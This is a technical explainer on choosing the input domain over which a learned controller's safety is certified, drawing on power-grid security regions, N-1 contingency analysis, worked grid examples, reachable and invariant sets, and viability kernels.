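# Defining the input domain over which a learned controller's safety must be guaranteed

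## What an input domain is and why every guarantee depends on one

The input domain of a safety guarantee is the set of inputs for which the guarantee holds. A learned controller is a decision rule, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. It maps measurements of a system's state to an action or a setpoint (a target value for a piece of equipment). Engineers can sometimes prove that a learned controller never produces an unsafe output, but each proof applies only to a stated set of inputs, which someone has to choose. If that set leaves out inputs the controller receives in operation, the system can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

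Power engineers have faced a version of this choice for decades, because they have to know the conditions under which a grid can run safely. A few of their terms make the problem concrete.

### A grid in miniature

A grid consists of buses, where equipment connects, and the lines between them. Generators supply power at some buses, and loads (customers' demand) draw it at others. Each line has a limit on the power it can carry, and each generator has a minimum and maximum output. An operating point is one complete setting of generation, load and topology at a given moment, where topology means which components connect to which. Engineers often express quantities in per-unit (pu) values, which are multiples of a reference value. Nominal voltage is 1.0 pu, and a flow of 48 MW is 0.48 pu when the reference power is 100 MW.

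Suppose a town has one local generator, which can produce up to 80 MW, and two parallel circuits to the outside grid, which can carry up to 25 MW each. The town can therefore import up to 50 MW. If imported power is cheaper than local power, the cheapest way to meet a demand of 80 MW is to import 50 MW and generate 30 MW locally.

The optimal power flow problem (OPF) is to find the cheapest plan that respects every limit. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu et al., 2020) applies neural networks to its DC form, a linear approximation that holds voltage magnitudes constant and makes the flow on each line proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The AC form keeps the full physics, so voltage magnitudes vary, reactive power has to balance as well as active power, and the power entering at each bus is a quadratic function of the voltages. Solving the AC form thousands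 of times is slow, so researchers train networks to imitate the solver. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath et al., 2025) reports measured speed-ups of 40 to about 60,000 times.

A grid must also stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, a requirement called N-1 security. Under the European Union's rules for transmission operators, a grid is in its normal state only if it is within its limits now and would stay within them after any event on a contingency list, allowing for the remedial actions available. The town's cheapest plan fails this requirement unless the generator can ramp up in time, because losing one circuit would put 50 MW on the other, twice its limit.

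### What a guarantee covers

Suppose engineers train a network to read the town's demand and set the local generator. A guarantee about such a rule f has the form

f(x) ∈ F for every x ∈ X,

where X is a set of inputs and F is the set of acceptable outputs. Giraud and colleagues write theirs in exactly this way. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the general version: a specification pairs a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs, and the task is to decide whether the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition. For a network acting as a controller, as *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) describes it, the inputs are valid states of the system and the outputs to rule out are control actions known to be unsafe. F may vary with the input. At a demand of d megawatts, the town's generator has to produce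 at least d − 50 and at most 80.

Suppose the engineers choose X to be demand d from 60 to 100 MW, and the network sets local output to d − 48 MW on that range. Imports are then always 48 MW, and local output runs from 12 to 52 MW. Both are within limits, so the guarantee holds.

Then demand reaches 105 MW. The same proof could hold for two networks that differ at 105 MW but are identical on every input from 60 to 100 MW, since they cannot be distinguished by their behavior in that range. One continues the pattern and generates 57 MW, which keeps imports at 48 MW. The other levels off at 52 MW because its training data held no demand above 100 MW, so imports rise to 53 MW, 3 MW over the limit. The guarantee is the conditional "if x is in X, then f(x) is in F." At 105 MW the "if" part is false, so the conditional is true whatever the controller does.

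### Three sets and the condition that links them

It helps to distinguish three sets. The certified domain is the set of inputs for which engineers have proved or estimated a guarantee. The plausible set contains the inputs the system can be expected to receive in deployment. The secure set contains the states in which all operating limits hold. Power engineers call it a security region when they express it in terms of quantities an operator can choose or forecast.

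A proof shows that every input in the certified domain leads to a state in the secure set. That makes the deployed system safe only if a further condition holds:

plausible set ⊆ certified domain.

Verifying the network cannot establish this condition. It is a claim about weather, customers and equipment.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, show how to meet the condition by construction. They start with a set S of states of the world and an observation process g, which gives the inputs each state can produce. Their "feasible input space" is the same as the plausible set and contains every x such that x ∈ g(s) for some s in S. Their test network estimates a camera's position on a road from a 32-by-32-pixel image. They divided the possible camera positions into small cells, drew a box around the images each cell can produce, and bounded the network's error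 on each box. The result holds for every feasible input because the boxes together cover the feasible input space.

This worked in an idealized world with one road, a fixed camera height and exactly known geometry. Even there, Yang and Rinard knew of no tractable way to decide whether an arbitrary image is feasible, and could check only whether it falls inside one of the boxes. They also chose the limits on S themselves (an offset of up to 40 length units and an angle of up to 60 degrees). Nobody has a comparable formula for a town's future demand, so a grid's plausible set has to come from records, forecasts and judgment.

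Engineers also cannot assume that every plausible state is secure. SONI, which operates Northern Ireland's grid, must keep it within limits even after a single contingency, but its own standards allow for emergencies that may force it to operate outside those limits. A controller certified only for secure starting states has no guarantee during such emergencies, when a guarantee arguably matters most.

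### Three ways to draw the domain badly

A domain can be misspecified in three ways. The first is to make it too small, so that real inputs fall outside it, as on the 105 MW day. *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) warns of the same problem in ordinary testing, where a model can do very well on its test data but very badly on deployment data with different statistics, so the test results lead people to trust it too much.

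A smaller input domain gives a better-looking certificate, so it is tempting to certify less than the full set of plausible inputs. Venzke and colleagues certified networks for loads between 60% and 100% of their maximum. When they narrowed the range to between 68% and 92%, all the worst-case bounds on three test grids fell below a fifth of their original values. They reasonably concluded that networks should be trained on a wider domain than the one in use. But an engineer could also lower the bounds just by certifying a smaller domain, even though the set of plausible inputs would stay the same.

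A domain can also be too large. If the town's engineers tried to certify demand from 60 to 150 MW, the proof would fail however good the network was, because no setting serves the town above 130 MW. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of maximum load because the OPF problem frequently had no solution beyond it. Implausible inputs can cause problems well below that limit. Giraud and colleagues generated training data in which loads tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75, but certified a box domain, in which each load varies over its own range independently of the others. Their proofs therefore have to cover cases where half the loads are at their maximum and the other half at their minimum, and any violation in those cases counts toward the bound.

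Even when the proof succeeds, an oversized domain can make a controller needlessly conservative. A guard accepts or rejects a proposed action based on what it can observe. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that the most permissive sound guard accepts an action only if it is acceptable in every world that fits the observation, so adding worlds can only shrink the set of actions it accepts. In the town, at 80 MW of demand with both circuits working, any local output from 30 to 80 MW is acceptable. A guard that cannot observe the circuits and must allow for the loss of one can accept only 55 to 80 MW. If it must allow for the loss of both, it can accept only 80 MW, and if demand exceeds 80 MW, it can accept nothing. Grid operators pay for protection against single failures but mostly not against every combination of them, so how large a domain is too large is partly a judgment about cost.

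The hardest error to notice is a missing variable. Suppose one of the town's circuits trips while demand is 80 MW, which is in the middle of the network's certified domain. Demand is the network's only input, so it still sets generation to 32 MW. The remaining 48 MW must then arrive over a circuit that can carry only 25 MW. The proof is still correct for the old acceptable set, which began at 30 MW, but the acceptable set now begins at 55 MW.

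Venzke and colleagues state that their guarantees assume a fixed topology. Conventional practice also ties limits to topology. In 2017 the glossary of NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, defined a system operating limit as applying to "a specified system configuration". In *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) studied learned models that predict a grid's voltages and flows without information about its topology. The models' errors grew by one to two orders of magnitude after a line outage, because the outage changes the correct answer for the same inputs.

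Adding the missing variable to the list of inputs is not enough. Jolotia and Pareek also tested a network that receives the new topology as an input, and it degraded just as badly on outages absent from its training. The failure was milder in *Loop-OPF* (2026), where two models that take topology as an input were trained on 22 line outages and 22 generator outages, then tested on 7 new outages of each kind. On three congested grids, their flow violations ranged from 2.5% to 17.6%. Broader training helps. In the *PFΔ* (2025) benchmark, models trained only on the intact grid generally did poorly after one or two outages, and including single outages in the training data improved results in both cases. These results are accuracy measurements on simulated grids, not proofs, but they suggest that a domain that includes the missing variable often still covers too few of its values, so engineers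 must also decide which topologies to cover.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The guarantees discussed so far are worst-case guarantees, which hold for every input in the certified domain. A probabilistic guarantee instead limits how often failure occurs when inputs come from a stated distribution D. Under such a guarantee, the probability that f(x) falls outside F is at most ε.

Sampling can support a probabilistic guarantee. A controller that fails on more than a fraction ε of inputs will pass all n independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, regardless of the network's size. For ε = 1% and n = 299, this bound is just under 5%, so 299 tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

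Sampling cannot support a worst-case guarantee over a continuous domain. Stiasny and colleagues point out that dividing each of ten inputs into just ten steps requires ten billion evaluations, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes the same point about images. Neural network verification instead computes bounds for a whole set of inputs at once. On a 118-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues found that the worst breach of a generator limit among 100,000 sampled inputs was 149 MW, while the proved worst case was 998 MW (both figures are averages over five networks). Some tools now offer both approaches. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes a sampling mode for networks too large for its exhaustive set-based analysis.

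For a probabilistic guarantee, the domain includes the distribution of inputs, which can be wrong just as the range of inputs can. Suppose the town's demand exceeds 100 MW on one day in 200. A controller that fails only on those days, and on all of them, still satisfies a 1% bound on the probability of failure. If a heat wave then raises demand to 105 MW every afternoon, the controller fails every afternoon, and the guarantee holds only for a distribution that no longer describes the town. A worst-case guarantee still holds after such a distribution shift, however common the difficult inputs become, provided that the inputs stay inside the certified domain and no variable left out of the domain's definition has changed.

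### Why the grid is a good test case

In a grid, engineers know the equations that connect inputs to consequences, so they can check an output against physics instead of someone's opinion of the right answer. They have mapped secure operation as a region for decades. *Assured autonomy* (2025) notes that grid operators "do not optimize 'on average'" but work within explicit limits and against credible contingencies. Researchers have also formally verified learned substitutes for grid solvers, and Giraud and colleagues did so on test systems of up to 793 buses. Here, verification means computing a bound on how far an output could breach a limit, and that bound may be poor. Their best voltage bound for the largest grid allows a breach of 0.35 pu, or 35% of nominal voltage, and they accept that it may have to come down before wide use.

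Several kinds of evidence can inform the choice of domain. Theories of security regions and reachable states show what a correct domain would look like if the system model is right. Computed proofs show how a particular network behaves inside a chosen domain, and data studies show how well sampled or recorded operating points cover it. Mathematical bounds show how far a guarantee can degrade under a shift of known size, while simulations test the shifts researchers thought to include. Failures in operation reveal conditions designers left out. Written domains, such as the operational design domain of an automated vehicle, record the conditions designers chose to cover.

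## How power engineers map the region of secure operation

Engineers traditionally check a grid one operating point at a time. They specify the generation and load, solve the power flow equations for the remaining voltages and flows, and compare the results with the limits. To test a fault, they simulate it from that operating point and see whether the grid recovers, so each run covers only one point and one fault.

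Engineers still use this point-wise method widely, but its answers do not carry over to nearby points. Oluić (2019), in *Dynamic Security Region Assessment*, notes that a small change in the operating point may turn a stable system unstable. A "yes" also does not show how close the point is to failure.

A security region contains all the secure operating points. An operator who knows its boundary can use simple arithmetic to check whether the current operating point is secure, measure its distance to the boundary, and see which changes would increase that distance. The region is also a natural starting point for a learned controller's certified domain, because engineers derive it from the physics of the grid rather than from the available data.

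### From boxes to flat boundaries

The idea of mapping this region dates from the late 1970s. *Constructing Convex Inner Approximations of Steady-State Security Regions* (Nguyen, Dvijotham and Turitsyn, 2017) credits the original work on inner approximations to Schweppe and collaborators. An inner approximation is a simpler shape that fits entirely inside the true region, so every point in it is secure, although some secure points lie outside it. Banakar's McGill University thesis, *Analysis and characterization of general security regions in power networks* (1980), studied steady-state security in what it calls a "region-wise or set-theoretic framework".

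In *Steady-State Security Regions of Power Systems*, Wu and Kumagai (1982) defined the region as a set of power injections for which the power flow equations have a solution within the equipment's limits. An injection is the net power entering the grid at a bus, positive for generation and negative for load. They derived a separate range of injections for each bus. Together these ranges form a box domain with a worst-case guarantee, since the grid is secure whenever every injection lies within its range.

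Kaye and Wu (1982) extended the approach to faults in *Dynamic security regions of power systems*. They call a state dynamically secure with respect to a given disturbance if the grid, starting from that state, remains stable after the disturbance. They replaced the nonlinear terms in the model with linear ones and bounded the error to obtain conditions under which every pre-fault state in a polytope (a shape with flat faces) is secure.

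Boxes let an operator check each bus separately, but the early ones often left out secure points that operators wanted to use. *A New Method for the Construction of Maximal Steady-State Security Regions* (Liu, 1986) presents a way to enlarge them. The method starts with a box from an explicit formula, moves its upper and lower limits outward in as many dimensions as possible, and then solves a set of optimization problems to reach a maximal region. It relies on the DC model of the grid.

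Researchers at Tianjin University, who have worked on security regions since the 1980s, replaced the box with a less restrictive shape. In 1990 they fitted many simulated boundary points and found that a single hyperplane described them well. A hyperplane is a flat boundary given by one linear equation, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Theory and Method of Power System Integrated Security Region*, regard this as the program's most critical finding about the shape of these regions. They report that one or a few hyperplanes can approximate the practical boundaries within the range that matters to engineers.

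Modern boxes can still be very conservative. Nguyen, Dvijotham and Turitsyn write the power flow equations in the form

x = F(x; u),

where u stands for the injections (rescaled by voltage) and x for the unknown voltages and angles. They draw a polytope of acceptable values around the present x. If F maps this polytope into itself for every u in a box, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that each of those inputs has a power flow solution inside the polytope, and therefore within limits. An optimizer then searches for a large box with this property. Any box that passes the test is valid, even if a larger one exists.

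On two-dimensional cross-sections of six test grids, the largest with 1,354 buses, the certified sets covered between 3.6% and 53% of the true regions. On the 118-bus grid, the certified set reached the true boundary in at least one direction but covered only 8.3% of the region. An engineer who tested it only in that direction would wrongly conclude that it could not be larger.

### Four requirements for security

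Yu and colleagues define the full security region as the intersection of four regions, each for a different requirement.

| Region | What a secure point must satisfy | What happens beyond the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state | The power flow equations have a solution within all voltage, current and equipment limits | A line overloads or a voltage leaves its range |
| Transient | After a stated fault, the generators stay in step with one another | One or more generators lose synchronism |
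| Static voltage | The network can deliver the power that loads demand | Voltage collapses, because no power flow solution exists |
| Small-disturbance | Small fluctuations die out | Fluctuations grow, either steadily or as a widening oscillation |

The transient region needs the most detailed description, because it depends on where the fault occurs, how long it lasts, and which lines the protection system disconnects to clear it. In *A Practical Method for Constructing Dynamic Security Region*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues simulated a short circuit on one line of a standard 39-bus test grid. From the same starting point, the grid remained stable when the fault lasted 0.18 seconds but became unstable when it lasted 0.22 seconds. A domain that lists the fault but omits its duration could therefore be wrong.

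Safety guarantees for learned power grid controllers often cover only some of the requirements for secure operation. The guarantees that Venzke and colleagues and Giraud and colleagues computed for their neural networks concern steady-state limits. A neural network could meet all of these limits and still choose a setpoint from which the grid would lose synchronism after a fault.

### The choice of coordinates

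Engineers can draw a security region in several spaces. State space uses the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. Injection space uses the power entering at each bus. Decision space uses the quantities specified before solving the power flow equations, such as generator outputs, generator voltages and loads. Cut-set space uses the flows on a group of lines whose removal would split the grid in two. Dispatchers like to monitor these flows because there are only a few of them.

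The choice of variables affects how useful the boundary is. Kaye and Wu defined their region by angles before the fault, which operators cannot set directly. *Power System Dynamic Security Region and Its Approximations* (2006) defines the transient region by variables that the dispatcher controls before the fault, so the dispatcher can act on the distance to the boundary.

The choice also determines whether the region is unique and connected, meaning in one piece. For a given topology and given component parameters, Yu and colleagues describe their regions in injection space as uniquely determined and independent of the grid's present operating state. Engineers can therefore compute the boundary in advance and store it. Nguyen and colleagues, however, state that the steady-state region is generally non-convex and may not be connected. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two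 of its points stays inside it.)

The two positions are compatible because the Tianjin work, by convention, fixes the voltage at a reference bus and counts only the region inside the first boundary the grid would reach as it moved slowly outward from normal operation. This excludes any separate pocket of secure points farther out. The convention makes sense for a grid that changes gradually, since the grid would have to pass through insecure states to reach such a pocket. It is less safe for a learned controller that can jump between setpoints, or for a training set that samples the whole space, because either could include points from a pocket the map leaves out.

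Even with this convention, the region in cut-set space is not unique, because many patterns of injection produce the same flows. Makarov, Du and colleagues (2010) faced this problem in *Wide Area Security Region*, when they mapped part of the western North American grid for the US Department of Energy and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency. They described the security of a 15,334-bus model with eight power flows, so each point in their eight-dimensional space corresponds to many states of the grid. To obtain one boundary, they had to fix in advance how generation and load would change as the flows increased.

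They also give three criteria for choosing such coordinates. The set must contain enough information to predict security to the desired accuracy under every condition in the study, it should be as small as possible, and an operator must be able to control at least one of the coordinates. The first criterion is also a good test for a learned controller's inputs. The town's network would fail it because its only input was demand.

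### Building the boundary

Makarov and colleagues began at a solved operating point and increased the flows in a chosen direction, testing outages from a list of 366 contingencies along the way. The first limit violation marked a point on the boundary. Eight neighboring boundary points determine a hyperplane in eight dimensions. The researchers checked each hyperplane by moving the system from the starting point through the center of the face formed by those eight points until it violated a limit. If this new boundary point was more than 50 MW from the center, they replaced the hyperplane with eight new ones through the new point. The study produced 92 hyperplanes.

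Each hyperplane corresponds to an inequality

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₈d₈ ≤ L,

where the d's are the eight flows and the a's and L are stored constants. The distance from the present operating point to the hyperplane is

(L − a₁d₁ − … − a₈d₈) / √(a₁² + … + a₈²).

The smallest of these distances is the security margin. The coefficients of the nearest hyperplane give the direction in which the margin grows fastest. The hyperplanes were less conservative than Bonneville's existing charts, which showed only two or three quantities at a time, so engineers had to make pessimistic assumptions about the rest.

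Flat boundaries also make probabilities easier to calculate. If the injections are random, the left side of each inequality is a single random number, and the chance of crossing that boundary is the chance that the number exceeds L. Yu and colleagues report that this kind of simplification makes probabilistic assessments orders of magnitude faster.

But a hyperplane fitted to simulations is only an estimate. Makarov and colleagues warn that planes tangent to the boundary can overstate the region, and they suggest moving them inward or drawing planes through several boundary points. Those planes lie inside the region if it is convex, as Makarov and colleagues assume. Where the true boundary bends inward, a plane through its points can enclose insecure states. The 50 MW check makes a large error of this kind less likely but cannot rule it out between the tested points. The box of Nguyen and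 colleagues covers less of the region but has a proof.

The fitted boundaries can still be accurate. For the 0.18-second fault on the 39-bus grid, Zeng and colleagues built a boundary whose largest error across 20 critical points was 1.55%, well below the 5% they treat as acceptable in engineering calculations. Building it took 1.51 seconds, compared with up to 10 minutes for the traditional fitting method. This result covers only one fault on a small grid, and an operator would need a boundary for every fault on the list.

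### A three-bus example

In a small example grid, three identical lines join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, and each line can carry up to 100 MW. Generators at buses 1 and 2 inject P1 and P2 megawatts, and a load at bus 3 consumes the total. The DC model, which ignores losses, is accurate enough here.

Power from bus 1 can reach the load directly or through bus 2. The route through bus 2 is twice as long, so it carries half as much: two thirds of P1 flows along the direct line and one third takes the detour. Power from bus 2 divides in the same way. Adding the two contributions gives the flow on each line:

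- line 1–3 carries (2P1 + P2)/3
- line 2–3 carries (P1 + 2P2)/3
- line 1–2 carries (P1 − P2)/3, with a negative value meaning flow from bus 2 to bus 1.

With a limit of 100 MW on each line, the intact grid is secure when

2P1 + P2 ≤ 300 and P1 + 2P2 ≤ 300.

Line 1–2 never reaches its limit inside this region. The region has corners at (0, 0), (150, 0), (100, 100) and (0, 150) and an area of 15,000 MW².

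The region shrinks if the grid must also survive the loss of any one line. If line 1–3 fails, all the power has to arrive over line 2–3, so P1 + P2 can be at most 100. Losing line 2–3 gives the same condition. Losing line 1–2 requires only that P1 and P2 each be at most 100, which the first condition already ensures. The N-1 secure region is therefore the triangle P1 + P2 ≤ 100, with an area of 5,000 MW², a third of the intact region.

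A box inside this triangle gives P1 and P2 separate upper limits that add up to at most 100 MW. The largest such box is a 50-by-50 square with an area of 2,500 MW², which is half the area of the N-1 region.

The point (60, 60) shows why the fault list matters. Lines 1–3 and 2–3 each carry 60 MW and line 1–2 carries nothing, so every line is well within its limit. But if line 1–3 fails, line 2–3 has to carry 120 MW, so the point is secure for the intact grid but insecure under N-1.

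The point (40, 30) is secure in both cases, so a point-wise check would not distinguish them. But the nearest boundary is about 85 MW away for the intact grid and only (100 − 70)/√2, or about 21 MW, away under N-1.

The example also shows how a reduced set of coordinates loses information. Suppose an operator sees only the flow on line 1–3, which is 60 MW. The grid could be at (90, 0), which is N-1 secure, or at (60, 60), which is not. Adding the flow on line 2–3 resolves the ambiguity, because the two flows sum to P1 + P2.

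### What carries over to a learned controller

A security region is valid only for the topology, component parameters and fault list used to draw it. Suppose the grid is operating at (40, 30) when line 1–3 trips. All 70 MW moves to line 2–3 and the grid stays within its limits, as N-1 security requires. But the triangular region no longer applies, because losing line 2–3 would now cut off bus 3 completely, so no operating point that serves the load is N-1 secure. A controller's inputs could all still lie inside its certified domain after the trip, as with the town's tripped circuit.

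Parameter changes can be just as damaging and harder to notice. If hot weather reduces each line's limit to 80 MW, the N-1 region shrinks to P1 + P2 ≤ 80, and a corner of the 50-by-50 square falls outside it. A certified domain should therefore include topology and line ratings as variables, or state them as conditions that someone checks during operation.

Using a published region requires the same care with its fault list. *A Point-Hyperplane Geometry Method for Operational Security Region of Renewable Energy Generation* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps the wind and solar output a grid can absorb under normal conditions, without outages. That suits the paper's purpose of measuring how much renewable generation a grid can host. But in the triangle, using the region without outages in place of the N-1 region would make the domain three times too large.

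Wan and colleagues count a level of renewable output as secure if some setting of the other equipment keeps the grid within limits. No controller can keep the grid within limits outside this region, but a particular controller may still choose an unsuitable setting inside it. In the intact triangle, a load of 180 MW is within the region because a split of 90 and 90 works, but a split of 150 and 30 overloads line 1–3. Only values of P1 from 60 to 120 MW are acceptable at that load, so engineers still have to verify that the controller's choice of P1 falls in that range.

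Many neural network verifiers take box-shaped input domains, so the choice of coordinates affects how much of the secure region the box leaves out. At a load of 90 MW, the N-1 region allows generator 1 to produce anything from 0 to 90 MW, but the 50-by-50 box allows only 40 to 50 MW. If generator 1 is the cheaper one, the box raises the cost of power without making the grid safer.

The waste grows quickly with the number of inputs. If n generators share a single limit on their total output, the largest box covers n!/nⁿ of the region, which is 50% for two generators, 22% for three, 3.8% for five and less than 0.04% for ten. Better coordinates can remove the waste entirely in this case. If engineers describe the triangle by total output and generator 1's share of that total, the N-1 region becomes a box, with the total ranging from 0 to 100 MW and the share from 0 to 1.

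A smaller box can also be better than the largest one. A box of 70 by 30 has an area of 2,100 MW², less than the square's 2,500. But if generator 1 is a wind farm that produces up to 70 MW and generator 2 is a steady plant that never exceeds 30 MW, the smaller box contains every plausible input, unlike the square. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by letting the user choose what to maximize, such as an equal margin for every uncertain input or the probability that a random input falls inside the box. Maximizing the probability requires a distribution of inputs, which the grid's equations do not provide.

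### Secure states and expected states

A security region shows which operating points are secure but not which are plausible, and this is the main limit of the comparison with learned controllers. Makarov and colleagues had to judge separately where their grid would operate. They assumed that six of their eight flows would run only from north to south, and they did not try to map the rest of the space because the system would not operate there under normal conditions. They based that assumption on knowledge of how the grid is used and its physical limits, and the hyperplanes do not test it.

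Operators also work to keep the grid inside its region. When the margin is too small, the method of Makarov and colleagues changes the output of the generators that influence it most, reduces customers' load only if that is not enough, and then checks the margin again. The western grid's rules described in their report did allow flows to exceed a path's limit for up to 20 minutes where stability set the limit and up to 30 minutes where equipment heating did.

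The grid has therefore long stayed within its region partly because people and automatic controls return it there. A learned controller also receives inputs, such as weather and demand, that nothing returns to a region in this way. If the controller takes over adjusting generation, its own decisions help determine whether the grid stays in the region, and experience with human operators is weak evidence of how the controller will behave. Engineers then have to calculate which states the grid can reach under the new controller, and whether there is a set of secure states that the grid, once inside, can never leave.

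## Which states the controlled system can reach, and which it cannot leave

A controller that acts repeatedly helps determine its own input domain, because each action moves the system to the next state the controller must handle. Suppose the town installs a battery that stores up to 40 MWh and can charge or discharge at up to 10 MW. Human operators have always kept between 15 and 35 MWh in it, so engineers train and certify a learned controller on that range. On evenings when electricity is expensive, the controller discharges more than the operators did, and one night it leaves only 5 MWh. Demand and weather were normal that night, so the controller's own decisions took the battery outside the certified domain, and nobody could have seen this coming from the operators' records. The same can happen to an AI agent whose commands change the files it reads next.

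With a model of the system, engineers can calculate where the controller will take it. Let x be the state, π the controller, and w a disturbance, meaning anything the controller does not influence, such as demand. The next state is

x′ = f(x, π(x), w).

Engineers still have to choose the starting states X₀, the set of disturbances W and the model f. These determine which states the controller will visit, so engineers no longer have to guess those states.

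### Reachable sets and invariant sets

The forward reachable set at step t contains every state the system could be in after t steps. It begins with R₀ = X₀, and each later set follows from the one before:

Rₜ₊₁ = {f(x, π(x), w) : x ∈ Rₜ and w ∈ W}.

Computing these sets exactly is generally intractable, as Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Engineers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set Oₜ with Rₜ ⊆ Oₜ. If Oₜ contains no unsafe state, the system is safe at step t. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the system might never reach that state. An over-approximation must include every reachable state, whereas a map of secure operating points can safely omit some secure points.

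A reachable set covers a limited number of steps. An invariant set S gives a guarantee for all time:

f(x, π(x), w) ∈ S for every x ∈ S and every w ∈ W.

If S also respects every operating limit, it makes a very good certified domain. A system that starts in S stays in S, so engineers have already calculated which states the controller will meet and need to forecast only W. A reachability calculation can also find an invariant set, because Oₜ is invariant if Oₜ₊₁ ⊆ Oₜ.

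### The loop for a neural controller

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives a simple version of the calculation for a network that chooses among a few actions.

1. Divide the state space into small cells. For each cell S, use a neural network verifier to find the set A of all actions the network could choose somewhere in S.
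2. Push the cell through the dynamics. The result is the region {f(s, a) : s ∈ S, a ∈ A}, which engineers enlarge to allow for disturbances.
3. Mark every cell that overlaps this region as reachable at the next step.
4. Do this for all cells that are reachable now, combine the results, and repeat for the next step.

They tried it on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the final division of the state space had 341,523 cells. They started with every cell marked as reachable. Over time the reachable set shrank to states at the goal, which proves that the controller always gets the car there. When they replaced the verifier with 100 random samples per cell, they missed an action in one cell, which would have made the proof incomplete.

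### Why the bounds grow looser

Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so errors can build up. Suppose the state is a single number x, the dynamics are x′ = x + u, and the network computes u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If x starts between 0.8 and 1, a verifier correctly finds that u lies between −0.5 and −0.4. Adding the two ranges gives 0.3 to 0.6 for the next state, but the true range is 0.4 to 0.5. The upper end, 0.6, comes from pairing x = 1 with u = −0.4, but the network outputs u = −0.5 when x = 1.

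The computed range becomes 1.5 times as wide at each step. By the sixth step it runs from about −1.13 to 1.15, while the true state lies between 0.0125 and 0.0156. If the safe range were −1 to 1, the calculation would fail to prove the system safe, even though its state is settling close to zero.

Jafarpour and colleagues warn that simply joining a network verifier to a reachability tool can produce overly conservative results like this. They instead bound the network's output between two linear functions of the state and analyze the controller and the system together. In the example, both functions would be −0.5x, and the calculation would give the true range.

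The shape of the sets used to enclose the reachable states adds another error. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has twice the area. Boxing the result again after each such rotation keeps doubling the area, so after ten steps the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions this "wrapping effect" as one way errors accumulate.

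Cells cause a similar problem, because a whole cell counts as reachable even if the reachable region touches only its corner. A cell can then appear to lead back to itself, in which case the calculation cannot show that the car ever leaves it. Julian and Kochenderfer split such cells until the problem disappeared. Smaller cells also give tighter bounds on the network's output, but the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

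Over-approximation reduces the range of disturbances a proof can cover. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance to the car's control input, they could prove that the car reached the goal for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with the disturbance always opposing the car's acceleration, it reached the goal at all levels below 0.5. They attribute part of this gap to over-approximation. Simulations with random disturbances did not reveal the limit, because the disturbances averaged out to zero and had no effect at any level.

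### A pilot outside the domain

Julian and Kochenderfer also applied the loop to neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. They proved that the two aircraft would be more than 100 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The analysis started 40 seconds before that loss and assumed that the other aircraft flew level and that the pilot responded at once, with acceleration within stated limits.

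The guarantee failed when the pilot could accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity, and also when the pilot could take up to three seconds to follow advice. With a delay, a pilot just below the other aircraft might receive advice to descend but continue climbing. Once the pilot is above the other aircraft, the system switches its advice to "climb". The pilot, now acting on the old advice, descends. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft come too close. A rule against reversing the advice more than once restored the guarantee.

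Engineers could find the problem only by including the pilot's delay in the model of how one state leads to the next. The delay was not an input to the networks, so checking their outputs over a larger range of altitudes and climb rates would not have revealed the problem.

### States that no controller can save

Some states satisfy every limit now but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the town expects demand of 140 MW for two hours. Imports and the local generator supply at most 130 MW, so the battery must provide the other 10 MW, or 20 MWh in total. If the battery has only 15 MWh when the peak begins, the system is still within every limit, but the battery will be empty after 90 minutes, and no controller can then meet the town's full demand.

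The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can still keep the system safe. If C is the set of states that respect all limits, the kernel is

K = {x ∈ C : some sequence of actions keeps every later state in C}.

K requires at least 20 MWh in the battery at the start of the peak, but only 10 MWh an hour earlier if there is enough spare power to charge at the full 10 MW.

Wang and colleagues call K the maximal safe set and show how to compute it. Let ℓ(x) be a margin that is negative when x violates a limit, and let M(x) be the smallest margin along the best possible future. Without disturbances,

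M(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of M(f(x, u))},

and K contains the states with M(x) ≥ 0. If M(x) is negative, every sequence of actions violates a limit sooner or later. It therefore makes no sense to demand a guarantee of lasting safety outside K, since even a perfect controller would fail to meet it. If the plausible set extends beyond K, more training will not help. The town needs a larger generator, a better battery or permission to cut some demand, all of which enlarge K.

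A particular controller can still be unsafe when the system starts inside K. With 12 MWh stored an hour before the peak, the town is in K, but a controller that waits instead of charging will take it out of K. A safety filter can prevent this by checking each proposed action and replacing it if the next state would have a negative M. If the model is right, the town then stays in K whatever the learned controller proposes.

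The main obstacle is computing K. The standard numerical method stores M on a grid of states, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues use this method for a car with five state variables on a race track. The maximal safe set lies farther from the edges of the track at higher speeds, because a faster car needs more room to turn or slow down.

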